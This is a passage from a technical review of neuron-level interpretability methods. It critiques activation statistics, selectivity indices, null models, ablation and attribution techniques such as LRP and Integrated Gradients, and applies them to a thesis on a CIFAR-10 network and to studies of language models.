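| 5 | 5.8 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 5.8 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
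| 7 | 6.0 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 6.7 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 8.0 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| 11 (live neurons) | 9.0 | 0.38 | 0.95 |

Including dead neurons substantially lowers the last layer's averages, to 6.8, 0.28 and 0.72, which implies that about a quarter of its 512 neurons are dead. The live neurons in the last two layers distinguish classes about equally well, but these lower averages could make the last layer seem worse.

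Szeliga displays neurons as heat maps, with a band for each layer and a cell for each neuron, which makes clusters of dead or hyperactive neurons easy to spot. However, each map's colours run from its own lowest value to its highest, so the same colour can stand for different values in different maps. The table is better than the heat maps for comparing layers.

Szeliga attributes the rise in active classes to specialisation, arguing that early neurons detect generic features that many classes share, while late neurons respond measurably differently to different classes. This explanation is plausible and fits what other researchers have seen in image networks. Szeliga also observes that the difference between early and late layers grew during training. This was partly because the number of active classes fell in the middle layers. In layer 7, for example, it fell from 6.8 after the first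 epoch to 6.0 after the fiftieth, so training did not make neurons throughout the network respond to more classes.

Szeliga expected the class sensitivity scores to rise in later layers, but they stayed between 0.42 and 0.47 up to layer 9 and then fell to 0.34. Szeliga suggests that the network may rely on features that are not specific to one class, and that the threshold of one standard deviation was too high.

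The main problem would remain even with a lower threshold. Suppose a perfect dog detector has an activation of 6 for every dog and 0 for everything else. Among 500 photographs in ten equal classes, only 22,500 of the 112,500 pairs from different classes include a dog. The detector's activation is the same for both photographs in every other pair, so its class sensitivity score is 0.2, however low the threshold. A neuron that specialises in one class therefore gets a low score, although the score was supposed to reveal such specialisation. This may be why the score fell in the late layers.

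The output-change scores were high throughout. Szeliga expected this because neurons help cause the output, but two photographs chosen at random from ten equally sized classes would usually get different labels anyway. The thesis does not report the network's accuracy, so it is unclear how often the network's labels differ from the true ones.

Some neurons had a class sensitivity score near 0 and an output-change score near 1. Szeliga found that these neurons responded to three photographs or fewer. If a neuron responds to only one photograph, its response can differ in only 450 of the 112,500 pairs of photographs from different classes, so its class sensitivity is 0.004. Its output-change score depends entirely on how that photograph's label compares with the others.

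Szeliga concludes that the two scores "failed to deliver the expected information" and proposes replacing both with averages. Class sensitivity would become the average change in activation when the class changes, and output change would become the average change in activation needed to alter the output. These would at least measure the size of an effect, not just how often it passes a threshold.

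Szeliga is more positive about active classes and bands, because their results "followed the expectation". This is weak validation, since a method that only confirms what researchers already believe about image networks might add nothing, and those beliefs might be wrong. Szeliga seems aware of this and proposes next applying the methods to problems where nobody knows the answer in advance.

### Other ways to summarise a neuron

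The *class selectivity index* measures how much a neuron favours one class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience. They average each channel over its positions, as Szeliga does, and then take its mean activation for each class. If $\mu_{max}$ is the highest of these means and $\mu_{-max}$ is the mean over all the other classes, the index is

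$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

The index is 0 if all the class means are equal and 1 if the neuron responds to only one class. The neuron with a mean of 6 for dogs and 1 for everything else has an index of 5/7, or 0.71. A neuron whose ten class means are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 has an index of (10 − 5)/(10 + 5), or 0.33. With 50 photographs per class and the same spread as before, this second neuron would probably also have ten active classes, so the index would distinguish the two neurons where the count of active classes would not.

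A neuron with a low index can still carry a lot of information. Morcos and colleagues point out that a neuron with a little information about every class would score low. They also measured *mutual information*, which is how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the class. In their CIFAR-10 networks, batch normalisation (a common technique that rescales activations during training) lowered selectivity but raised mutual information. They found that selectivity is a poor guide to how much a network depends on a neuron.

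A different index with the same name uses only a neuron's strongest responses. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) collects the images that activate a neuron most, weights their labels by activation, and gives a high score if one class dominates. The method also lists the classes to which the neuron is selective, which is useful, but it leaves out the neuron's moderate activations.

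Researchers can also display the whole distribution and leave the comparison to the viewer. *NeuralDivergence* (Park, Hohman and Chau, 2019) is an early interactive tool that shows each neuron as a horizontal bar, darker at activation values that more images produce. Users can compare classes, layers and individual images. The paper describes an imaginary security analyst investigating a cat photograph that the classifier VGG16 labels "dog" after an attacker has changed a single pixel. In the last two layers, the altered photograph's activations are quite unlike those of most dog images. The analyst wonders whether such a mismatch could reveal attacks in general. The paper offers this as an illustration and does not measure how often it would work.

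### Selecting neurons in language models

Language models have far too many neurons for anyone to inspect them all, so researchers often use activation statistics to pick out a few. For example, they might look for neurons that are specific to one language. A popular statistic is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which *Language Arithmetics* (2025) uses. For each neuron, the researcher measures how often it is active in each language, rescales these frequencies so that they add up to 1, and calculates their entropy:

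$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_{k} \tilde r_k \log \tilde r_k$$

Here $\tilde r_k$ is the rescaled frequency for language $k$. A neuron that is active on 80% of French tokens (words or parts of words) and 10% of tokens in each of English and Spanish has an entropy of 0.64. If the three frequencies were equal, the entropy would be 1.10. *Language Arithmetics* filters out neurons with weak activity and keeps the 1 to 5% with the lowest entropy.

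LAPE counts a neuron as active whenever its activation is above zero, which discards the size of the activation. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this misses neurons that are active in every language but at different levels. It also misses differences among negative activations, which many language models allow. The paper instead measures how far a neuron's distributions for two languages overlap:

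$$S[k,k'] = \int \min\big(p_k(v),\, p_{k'}(v)\big)\,dv$$

The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they are completely separate. For each neuron, the method splits the languages into the two groups with the least overlap between them. It selects the neuron if every language in one group overlaps very little with every language in the other.

Measuring overlap can also reveal differences that Welch's test would miss. Suppose an image neuron activates at about 1 for every dog, but at about 0 for half the cats and about 2 for the rest. The means for dogs and cats are equal, so a test of means shows no difference, but the two distributions hardly overlap.

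The researchers tested the method using activations on 100,000 tokens in each of seven languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, they selected 2,972 single-language neurons, compared with 4,587 for LAPE. They replaced each selected neuron's activation with its average over the other languages and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. On separate Wikipedia text, this worsened predictions in the intended language 4.9 times as much per neuron as with LAPE. The difference was clearest for English, where replacing the activations of LAPE's neurons had no measurable effect.

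*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* also compares sets of equal size, which helps because damage per neuron favours methods that select fewer neurons. It divides the damage to the target languages by the damage to the others. In Llama, the new method's ratio was 4 to 8 times LAPE's, but only 1.1 to 1.9 times that of a newer version of LAPE that also takes into account how often a neuron is active in its most frequent language. The new method did badly on Chinese when it was limited to single-language neurons. Over 90% of the neurons it linked to Chinese were also linked to other languages, most often Japanese. As with photographs, the choice of classes matters, because a researcher who allows only one language per neuron would conclude that Chinese has almost no neurons.

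Welch's test appears in this work too, though often as a way of ranking neurons. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven language models. For each phenomenon they had 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in grammaticality, along the lines of "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". They compared the sizes of the activations on the two sets of sentences and kept the 1% of units with the highest $t$. (These units are components of the output that each layer passes to the next, so they are not neurons in the sense used for Szeliga's network.)

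To check whether the selection was stable, Kryvosheieva and colleagues split the sentence pairs in half and selected units from each half separately. Depending on the phenomenon, 63 to 95% of the selected units were the same. Switching off the selected units reduced accuracy on held-out sentences by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for randomly chosen units. But the drop was 20.91 points in Gemma and 0.76 in DeepSeek, so a stable selection does not guarantee that a model relies on the selected units.

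Keeping the top 1% of units always yields a set, even if none of them responds to the phenomenon. A significance test can select no units, but with enough data it also selects units with tiny differences, and with enough units it selects many by chance. One of the seven models has 86,016 units, so about 4,300 would pass a test at the 5% level by chance.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, combine the two approaches. They looked for units that respond more to stories that require reasoning about what people believe or intend than to similar stories that don't. They kept at most the top 1% of units, and each had to pass Welch's test at the 5% level after a correction for the number of tests. In a stricter version, a unit had to respond more to every set of target stories than to every set of control stories. This often left less than 1% of the units,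 and the results generalised less consistently to new stories. Szeliga ran 15,360 tests for each epoch and describes no correction for the number of tests.

Activation statistics can also match neurons between networks, which would help someone who has to study a substitute for a closed model. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of independently trained language models on the same 10 million or so tokens of text and correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as a match if each had its highest correlation with the other. This method needs no labels, and it works even if the neurons are in a different order or their activations are on a different scale.

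Larger models had more matches, but doubling the number of neurons multiplied the number of matches by only about 1.4 to 1.6. Dravid and colleagues also found that the matched neurons became more selective in larger models, while the rest stayed less selective. A finding about a matched neuron in a substitute model therefore has some chance of holding in the closed model, but the share of neurons with a match shrinks as models grow.

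## Checking a neuron statistic against chance and against ablation

To interpret a neuron statistic, we need to know what value it would take for a neuron unrelated to the classes. Szeliga does not report these baselines, but we can calculate them from the definitions of the scores and the sample size.

### Chance levels for the pair scores

If the network assigns 50 of the 500 photographs to each class, every photograph shares its label with 49 of the other 499. A neuron whose activation is unrelated to the labels would therefore have an output-change score of 450/499, or 0.90. The average in layers 1 to 6 was 0.91, only 0.01 above chance.

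Rescaling the score so that 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum turns 0.91 into (0.91 − 0.902)/(1 − 0.902), or about 0.08, and the 0.95 of the last two layers into about 0.49. The late neurons differ from chance, but it is unclear whether the early ones do, because a score that rounds to 0.91 could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.13 on the new scale. If the network favoured some labels over others, the chance level would be somewhat below 0.90.

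For class sensitivity, suppose a neuron's activations follow the same normal distribution in every class. The threshold is one standard deviation, and the difference between two independent activations has a standard deviation √2 times as large. With $Z$ a standard normal variable, the score is

$$p_1 = P\left(|Z| > \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.48$$

A neuron with no class information would thus score higher than the average neuron in every layer of the network. The score also depends on how the activations are distributed. If they follow an exponential distribution, where most values are small and a few are large, an unrelated neuron would score only 0.37.

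The first five rows of the table are calculations for idealised neurons, assuming the network classifies every photograph correctly. The last three are averages from the thesis.

| Neuron | Class sensitivity | Output change |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to class, normal | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Unrelated to class, exponential | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Active for one photograph | 0.004 | 0.90 |
| Active for exactly one class | 0.20 | 1.00 |
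| Active for exactly five classes | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Layer 1 average | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Layer 10 average | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| Layer 11 average (live neurons) | 0.38 | 0.95 |

This suggests that skewed activations could explain the drop in class sensitivity that puzzled Szeliga. The exponential distribution has a skewness of 2, and the average skewness within classes was 2.25 in layer 10, compared with 0.84 or less in the first eight layers. Skewed activations would lower the score even if the late neurons carried no information about class, so the score can't show that they carry any, although they probably do.

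The table also explains why neurons that respond to three photographs or fewer have high output-change scores. Any such neuron would score about 0.90, whichever photographs it responded to. It is hard to tell how far individual neurons depart from chance, because the thesis gives 0.53 as the highest output-change score after 50 epochs. That can't be right when most layers average above 0.9. The table for class sensitivity has the same maxima, so they look like a copying error.

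### Active classes and the wrong comparison group

The active-class analysis uses 15,360 tests, ten for each neuron. If no neuron responded to class, testing at the 5% level would produce about 768 active classes by chance, an average of 0.5 per neuron. Roughly 40% of neurons would have at least one.

However, the thesis's averages imply about 10,500 active classes after 50 epochs, nearly 14 times as many. False positives could make individual entries wrong, but they don't explain the overall result. To rely on individual entries, a researcher can apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass.

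Neither correction solves the problem of the dog neuron in the previous section, which had ten active classes because the dogs raised the average of every comparison group. Suppose its mean is 11 for dogs and 2 for each of the other classes, with a standard deviation of 1 within every class. When we test cats, the other 450 photographs have a mean of 3 and a variance of 9, so

$$t = \frac{2 - 3}{\sqrt{1/50 + 9/450}} = \frac{-1}{0.2} = -5$$

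After a Bonferroni correction for 15,360 tests, $t$ needs to be beyond about ±4.8, so "cat" still counts as active. Without the correction, dogs need to stand out by only about three standard deviations for all ten classes to count as active. The difference between cats and the comparison group is real, so no test against chance will remove it. Comparing the classes two at a time would help, because cats would differ from dogs but not from ships, though this takes 45 tests per neuron instead of ten.

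A class can count as active even when the difference in activation is small. With 50 photographs in one group and 450 in the other, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations is enough. At that size, a random dog photograph would activate the neuron more than a random photograph of something else only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Few people would call this a dog neuron. Reporting the size of the difference beside the p-value would distinguish such neurons from strong detectors.

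Szeliga also misapplies the central limit theorem, reasoning that with about 50 photographs per class the activations should be close to normal. The theorem is about averages. If we roll a die 50 times, the rolls don't form a bell curve, but the averages of many such sets of 50 do. In layer 10, the activations have a skewness of 2.25, but their average over 50 photographs has a skewness of 2.25/√50, or 0.32, which is mild enough for a test of means.

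The Shapiro–Wilk results show that the activations themselves don't become normal. A sample of 50 from a normal distribution typically has a $W$ of about 0.97. Layers 3 to 6 came closest to normal, but their average $W$ was 0.95, which is at the cut-off for rejecting normality.

### What the dead salmon teaches

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The researchers ran a standard analysis but deliberately left out a correction for the number of places tested. They got false positives, places in the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotional situations.

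*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model, after randomising its weights. The experiment ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and tested whether its averaged activations correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level. A simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than one might expect from an untrained network.

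Correcting for multiple tests should remove the correlations, but the classifier's success is a harder problem. Random weights preserve some information about the sentence, and a classifier can find it. The result is real, but it does not show that the network computes sentiment. The paper therefore recommends *null models*, which are versions of the network or the data that lack what the researcher claims to have found.

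Two null models would suit Szeliga's network well. For the simpler one, a researcher shuffles the class labels among the 500 photographs and recalculates every statistic from the stored activations. Shuffling leaves each neuron's distribution of activations unchanged, so the shuffled scores give the right chance level even when that distribution is skewed.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 shuffles can be enough, since a result that beats all of them has a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. That works for one statistic, but 15,360 tests with a Bonferroni correction would need over 300,000 shuffles. A researcher can use fewer shuffles by recording the largest $t$ (ignoring its sign) across all neurons and classes in each shuffle, and accepting a result from the unshuffled data only if it exceeds at least 95% of these maxima.

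The other null model is an untrained network with the same layout. Shuffled labels would show whether a neuron's activations are related to class, but not whether the network had to learn that relation. A neuron with random weights might respond to blue and so distinguish ships and airplanes from frogs. In Szeliga's first layer, neurons had an average of 4.7 active classes after one epoch and 5.0 after fifty. The thesis has no measurements from before training, so we can't tell how much of the 4.7 was there from the start. A partly trained network, or one with a single layer reset to random weights, could narrow down when and where a pattern arose.

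The paper exempts exploratory work from its framework because such checks could burden work meant to produce ideas rather than confirm them. But Szeliga also takes the expected pattern of active classes as evidence that the method is valid, and an untrained network might produce part of that pattern.

### How much data a neuron's label needs

If someone picks the most dog-like of 1,536 neurons, its score on the photographs used to pick it will be too high, because part of that score is due to chance. Testing on a second sample of photographs guards against this, and would show which of Szeliga's active classes reappear.

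Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how much data is enough. They study *neuron identification*, in which an algorithm chooses from a list the concept that best matches a neuron's activations on a set of inputs. They observe that this is roughly machine learning in reverse, because it looks for a label that fits a given neuron instead of a network that fits given labels. The theory that bounds the gap between a classifier's measured and true performance can therefore be adapted to neuron labels.

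Suppose we count a neuron as either active or inactive and measure accuracy, the share of photographs on which its activity agrees with the presence of the concept. With $n$ photographs and $|C|$ candidate concepts, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that every measured accuracy is within

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. For 500 photographs, ten classes and $\delta = 0.05$, $r$ is 0.077. The true accuracy of the chosen concept could then be up to $2r$, or about 0.15, below that of the best one. Raising the number of candidates to 1,000 only increases $r$ to 0.10, but halving $r$ takes four times as many photographs.

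The margin $r$ is much wider for AUROC, the probability that a random photograph with the concept activates the neuron more than a random photograph without it. If a tenth of the photographs contain the concept, $r$ is 0.26, about half the range between a useless label (AUROC 0.5) and a perfect one (AUROC 1). Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 13,300 photographs. These margins are worst-case guarantees, and typical errors are smaller.

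In simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy stabilised fastest of the five measures compared, both for an ordinary concept and for one that appears in a thousandth of the images. But a measure can stabilise quickly at an uninformative value. In the rare-concept simulation, the neuron was active for 5% of images, so even a concept that appeared in no image would have an accuracy of 95%. Accuracy for the simulated concept was only slightly higher, at 95.08%, even though the neuron responded to 90% of the images that contained it.

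Yan and colleagues also check whether a label is stable. They draw a new dataset from the original with replacement, so that some images appear several times and others not at all, and repeat the identification. After 100 rounds, they collect the most frequent concepts until these account for at least 95 of the rounds. This gives a set of plausible labels for the neuron instead of a single guess.

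They tried this on ResNet-50, an image classifier, with two identification methods. NetDissect, which compares the image regions that activate a neuron with regions that people have marked, gave more stable and concrete labels. CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text, gave more varied and abstract labels, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

The guarantee that the set contains the right concept depends on strong assumptions. The right concept has to be on the list, and it has to match the neuron better than every other candidate by some margin. A neuron that responds equally to cats and cars fails the second condition. The proof also treats the 100 rounds as independent, although they all reuse the same images, so one unrepresentative dataset could skew the results of most rounds in the same way.

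Yan and colleagues give the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that supposedly detects cloudy areas of the lung but really responds to markings specific to one hospital. If hospital markings aren't on the list, the method could return "lung opacity" in all 100 rounds. Even if the label is correct, the model may not use the neuron to reach its diagnosis.

### Whether selective neurons matter

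*Ablation* addresses that question by switching a neuron off and measuring the change in the output. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues used it to test whether a neuron's class selectivity predicts its importance. They set one neuron or channel at a time to zero and measured how much the network's error on test images increased. Their three networks classified handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and images from the larger ImageNet collection.

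In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was 0.095. In the eleven-layer CIFAR-10 network, it was −0.428, so ablating more selective channels tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Mutual information predicted the damage no better. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective neurons might even harm a network.

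This test can underrate a neuron that matters mainly to one class, because it averages the loss of accuracy over all classes. Suppose switching off a dog detector makes the network miss half the dogs. With ten equal classes, overall accuracy falls by only five percentage points. If switching off a general-purpose neuron lowers accuracy on every class by six points, that neuron would seem more important, although no class depends on it nearly as much.

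Zhou and colleagues replied along these lines in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They agreed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how removing it affects overall accuracy. But they found that removing a single unit could seriously damage accuracy on particular classes, and that selectivity helped to predict this damage. The two results are compatible because the first concerns accuracy across all classes and the second concerns accuracy on individual ones.

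In *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with an added penalty or reward for selectivity, rather than removing selective neurons from a finished network. Networks could lose much of their selectivity with little or no loss of accuracy, and some became more accurate. Increasing selectivity made them less accurate. This is good evidence that networks don't need very selective neurons. It doesn't show that a selective neuron in an ordinary network has no function, because a network trained under a penalty can learn to perform the same function in another way.

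Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues provide more evidence for looking at classes separately in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020). They trained small networks on handwritten digits, Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. When they switched off half the channels in the first layer of the Japanese-character network, accuracy fell by 30.9 percentage points for one class and 0.4 for another. In the clothing network, removing certain units improved accuracy on one class.

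Meyes and colleagues conclude that a neuron's activation strength, its selectivity and the effect of removing it are each insufficient on their own to show its importance. They base this largely on maps of neurons coloured by each measure, on which the clusters did not match. Their networks were small, and comparing maps is looser than computing correlations, as Morcos and colleagues did.

### Scoring selectivity and causal impact separately

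In the master's thesis *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) scored selectivity and causal impact separately for ten neurons in CLIP, a model that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers. Each neuron supposedly detects one concept, such as fire, sailboats or Donald Trump. The selectivity score is roughly the probability that an image of the concept activates the neuron more than another image does. To score causal impact, Bocini set the neuron's activation to zero and, separately, doubled it, then measured how far each change moved CLIP's 640-number description of the image. This score rises from 0 towards 1 as the average shift grows.

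| Neuron | Selectivity | Causal impact |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion model | 1.000 | 0.310 |
| Trump | 1.000 | 0.279 |
| Fire | 1.000 | 0.216 |
| Arabic alphabet | 1.000 | 0.207 |
| Puppies | 1.000 | 0.198 |
| Raised hand | 0.999 | 0.177 |
| Droplets | 1.000 | 0.157 |
| Sailboat | 1.000 | 0.136 |
| Australia | 1.000 | 0.102 |
| Mushrooms | 1.000 | 0.084 |

Converted back from the 0-to-1 scale, the average shift is about 9% of the description's length for the mushroom neuron and 37% for the fashion-model neuron. The two neurons have almost the same selectivity, so selectivity does not reflect this fourfold difference.

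This demonstration is useful, but it doesn't test whether selectivity predicts impact in general. Bocini chose neurons that were already highly selective, which left almost no variation in selectivity to correlate with impact. The thesis reports no impact scores for randomly chosen neurons, so we don't know whether 0.084 is low or 0.310 is high for that layer. We also can't tell from a shift in the description whether CLIP would label the image differently.

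Some of the thesis's statements do not match its table. The caption describes the Arabic neuron as having "zero causality", but the neuron's score of 0.207 is the fourth highest. Bocini also reports a strong trade-off between causal impact and robustness, which is how steady a neuron's activation stays when the image is distorted. The reported rank correlation is −0.76, but the ten published pairs of scores give about 0.02. The table supports the conclusion that equally selective neurons can differ in impact, but not the trade-off.

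### What ablation can miss

Ablation results also need checking, partly because they can depend on the value that replaces the activation. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing channels at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero. This could happen with selective neurons. If a dog detector has an activation of 6 for dogs and 0 for everything else, setting it to zero affects only the dogs. Its average over ten equally sized classes is 0.6, so fixing it at that value removes most of the dog signal and also adds a false one to every other photograph.

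Redundancy is a more serious problem. Suppose a network labels an image "dog" whenever the combined evidence from two ear detectors exceeds 3, and each detector contributes 4 when the image shows a dog. Switching off either one leaves 4, so the label stays the same, and testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Switching off both leaves 0, and the label changes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and describes it as a major reason why experiments on networks can support several incompatible explanations. Measuring class scores instead of labels would reveal some of these contributions, and ablating neurons in groups would reveal more, but there are too many groups to try them all, since even ten neurons have 1,023.

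Damage from ablation can also be misleading without a comparison, because removing any neuron might hurt performance a little. Kryvosheieva and colleagues therefore compared their selected language-model units with random ones. Meyes and colleagues add that harm from a single ablation doesn't show whether the neuron is important in itself or just part of an important path through the network.

Szeliga's network is small enough to repeat this experiment for every neuron. Switching off each of the 1,536 neurons in turn and running the 500 photographs takes 768,000 runs. With only 50 photographs per class, one changed label moves a class's accuracy by two percentage points, so the change in class scores would be a finer measure. A researcher could then check whether removing a neuron lowers the score of the class it responds to most, and by more than removing a random neuron from the same layer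 does.

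## Explaining one decision with attribution

A neuron whose removal barely changes a network's accuracy may still have determined the label of one photograph. Attribution can detect this, but there are many ways to divide the credit for an output, and they often give different results.

### How the methods divide credit

*Occlusion* is the simplest attribution method. The researcher covers one patch of the photograph, runs the network again and records how far the class score falls. Repeating this for every patch produces a heat map.

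*Gradient times activation* estimates a neuron's contribution to the score by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the score with respect to that activation. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses this method, which treats the score as changing linearly as the activation rises from zero. One forward pass and one backward pass give the contributions of all neurons. The same calculation on pixels is called gradient times input.

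*Integrated Gradients* accounts for gradients that change between a baseline, such as a black image, and the real photograph. It moves from the baseline to the photograph in small steps, averages each pixel's gradient over the steps, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from the score and works backwards. At each neuron, it splits the credit among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. If $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and $R_j$ is the credit of neuron $j$, then

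$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

The credit in each layer therefore adds up to the original score.

*LIME* makes many altered copies of the input and records the network's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the network near the original input, and uses the weights as the explanation.

*SHAP* uses Shapley values from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added. Values from other examples replace the features that have not yet been added. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 1,024 pixels and therefore 2<sup>1024</sup> possible subsets of pixels, so software for images approximates the result by blocking out groups of pixels.

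### Three neurons and an interaction

Suppose three neurons determine the score for "dog", and the score is 0.5 × ear + 0.8 × snout − 0.4 × whisker. For one photograph, gradient times activation gives these shares:

| Neuron | Activation | Gradient | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Snout | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Whisker | 2.0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

The shares add up to the score of 1.5. Switching off the ear neuron would lower the score by exactly its share. Integrated Gradients, LRP and Shapley values would divide the score the same way if they also used zero activation as the baseline.

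The agreement ends when neurons interact. Suppose the ear and snout neurons instead feed into another neuron, which adds max(0, ear + snout − 3) to the dog score. With an ear activation of 3 and a snout activation of 1, it adds 1, but either activation alone would add nothing. The whisker neuron's share is still −0.8, so the table covers only the ear and snout neurons.

| Method | Ear | Snout | Total |
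|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Switching off one at a time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Shapley values | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| LRP | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Both gradients are 1, so gradient times activation assigns four times as much credit as the neurons' actual contribution. Switching off either neuron removes the whole contribution, so each appears fully responsible. With Shapley values, whichever neuron is added second gets all the credit, so each gets half on average. For Integrated Gradients, the contribution stays at zero until both activations reach three-quarters of their final values, so the average gradient is 0.25. LRP splits the contribution of 1 in the ratio 3 to 1.

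All of these results are calculated correctly. The second row shows what would happen without the ear, and the last three give shares that add up. But a heat map labelled "importance" could show any of them if it doesn't name the method. Some of the methods are also closely related. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) note in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a common form of LRP is equivalent to gradient times input in networks that cut off at zero and have no biases. The two methods differ in this example because of the constant −3.

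### A neuron that matters for three photographs

Suppose 3 of the 50 airplanes in Szeliga's sample are seaplanes, and a neuron detects their floats. Its activation is 6 for those three photographs and 0 for the other 497. Its weight for the airplane score is 0.5, so it adds 3.0 to that score for each seaplane. The network scores each seaplane 8.0 for "airplane" and 7.0 for "ship". Without the neuron, the airplane score would be 5.0 and the network would classify each seaplane as a ship.

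The class averages barely show this. The neuron's mean for airplanes is 0.36, and Welch's test gives a $t$ of 1.77, below the 2.01 needed for significance. No other class passes the test either, so the neuron has no active classes and looks the same as a dead one. Switching it off would lower overall accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. But an attribution for any of the three seaplanes would give this neuron a share of 3.0, three times the margin between the two labels.

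Szeliga took the real neurons of this kind as a sign that the pair scores are too sensitive to outliers. That criticism is fair, but the outliers may be the cases that someone investigating a strange decision cares about. A different population statistic would have helped find the float detector, since its maximum activation of 6 stands out even though its mean does not. The researcher would still have to look at the three photographs and work out how the neuron affected their scores.

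The attribution for a seaplane doesn't generalise to other airplanes, since the float neuron contributes nothing when the image shows an airliner on a runway. Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022) go beyond single examples in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* by comparing the average activations of groups of inputs.

Averaging the explanations is not a reliable solution. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that recognises some ships by the wheelhouse, others by the sails and others by the bow, so the average heat map for ships only highlights the centre of the image. A linear model would not have this problem, because it gives each feature the same weight for every input.

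### Explaining thousands of decisions

The amount of computation required doesn't support Szeliga's claim that nobody could collect a representative sample of such explanations. Computing gradient times activation for all 500 photographs takes 500 forward passes and 500 backward passes, and Szeliga's statistics already require the forward passes.

Lapuschkin and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. They trained six networks to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. They saved each network at 200 points during training and computed LRP heat maps for the same 500 or more frames at every point, which makes at least 600,000 heat maps. For each object in the game, they divided the average credit per pixel by the average for the whole frame. Using only these explanations of single frames, they found a pattern across the whole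 set. The ball became important first, then the paddle, and after roughly 40 to 50 epochs the tunnels that good players dig at the sides of the wall.

The expensive part is having people read the heat maps, which Lapuschkin and colleagues agree does not scale well. Their solution, *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), groups similar heat maps so that a person only needs to inspect the groups. For each class, it:

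1. computes an LRP heat map for every image;
2. shrinks the maps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20;
3. links each map to the few maps most similar to it;
4. looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them.

The last step uses the eigenvalues of the matrix $L = D - W$, where $W$ records which maps are linked and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the number of links each map has. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. For example, four maps linked in two pairs give eigenvalues of 0, 0, 2 and 2. Real groups are rarely completely separate, so the researcher looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump to larger ones.

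Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. They compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older model that isn't a neural network. The two performed almost equally on horses, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%. But the older model's heat maps fell into four groups. In one, the model relied on the horse and rider, in another on hurdles and other surroundings, and in the remaining two on a copyright tag near the bottom of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried this tag.

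The researchers then edited the photographs to check this. Without the tag, the older model no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a photograph of a sports car, the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network.

The researchers had already found the tag by reading heat maps individually, so the grouping only confirmed it. The second discovery is better evidence for the method because manual inspection of heat maps from all 20 categories had missed it. The neural network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges, and SpRAy showed that the network was using the padding to recognise airplanes. Changing how they padded the images strongly affected the network's output.

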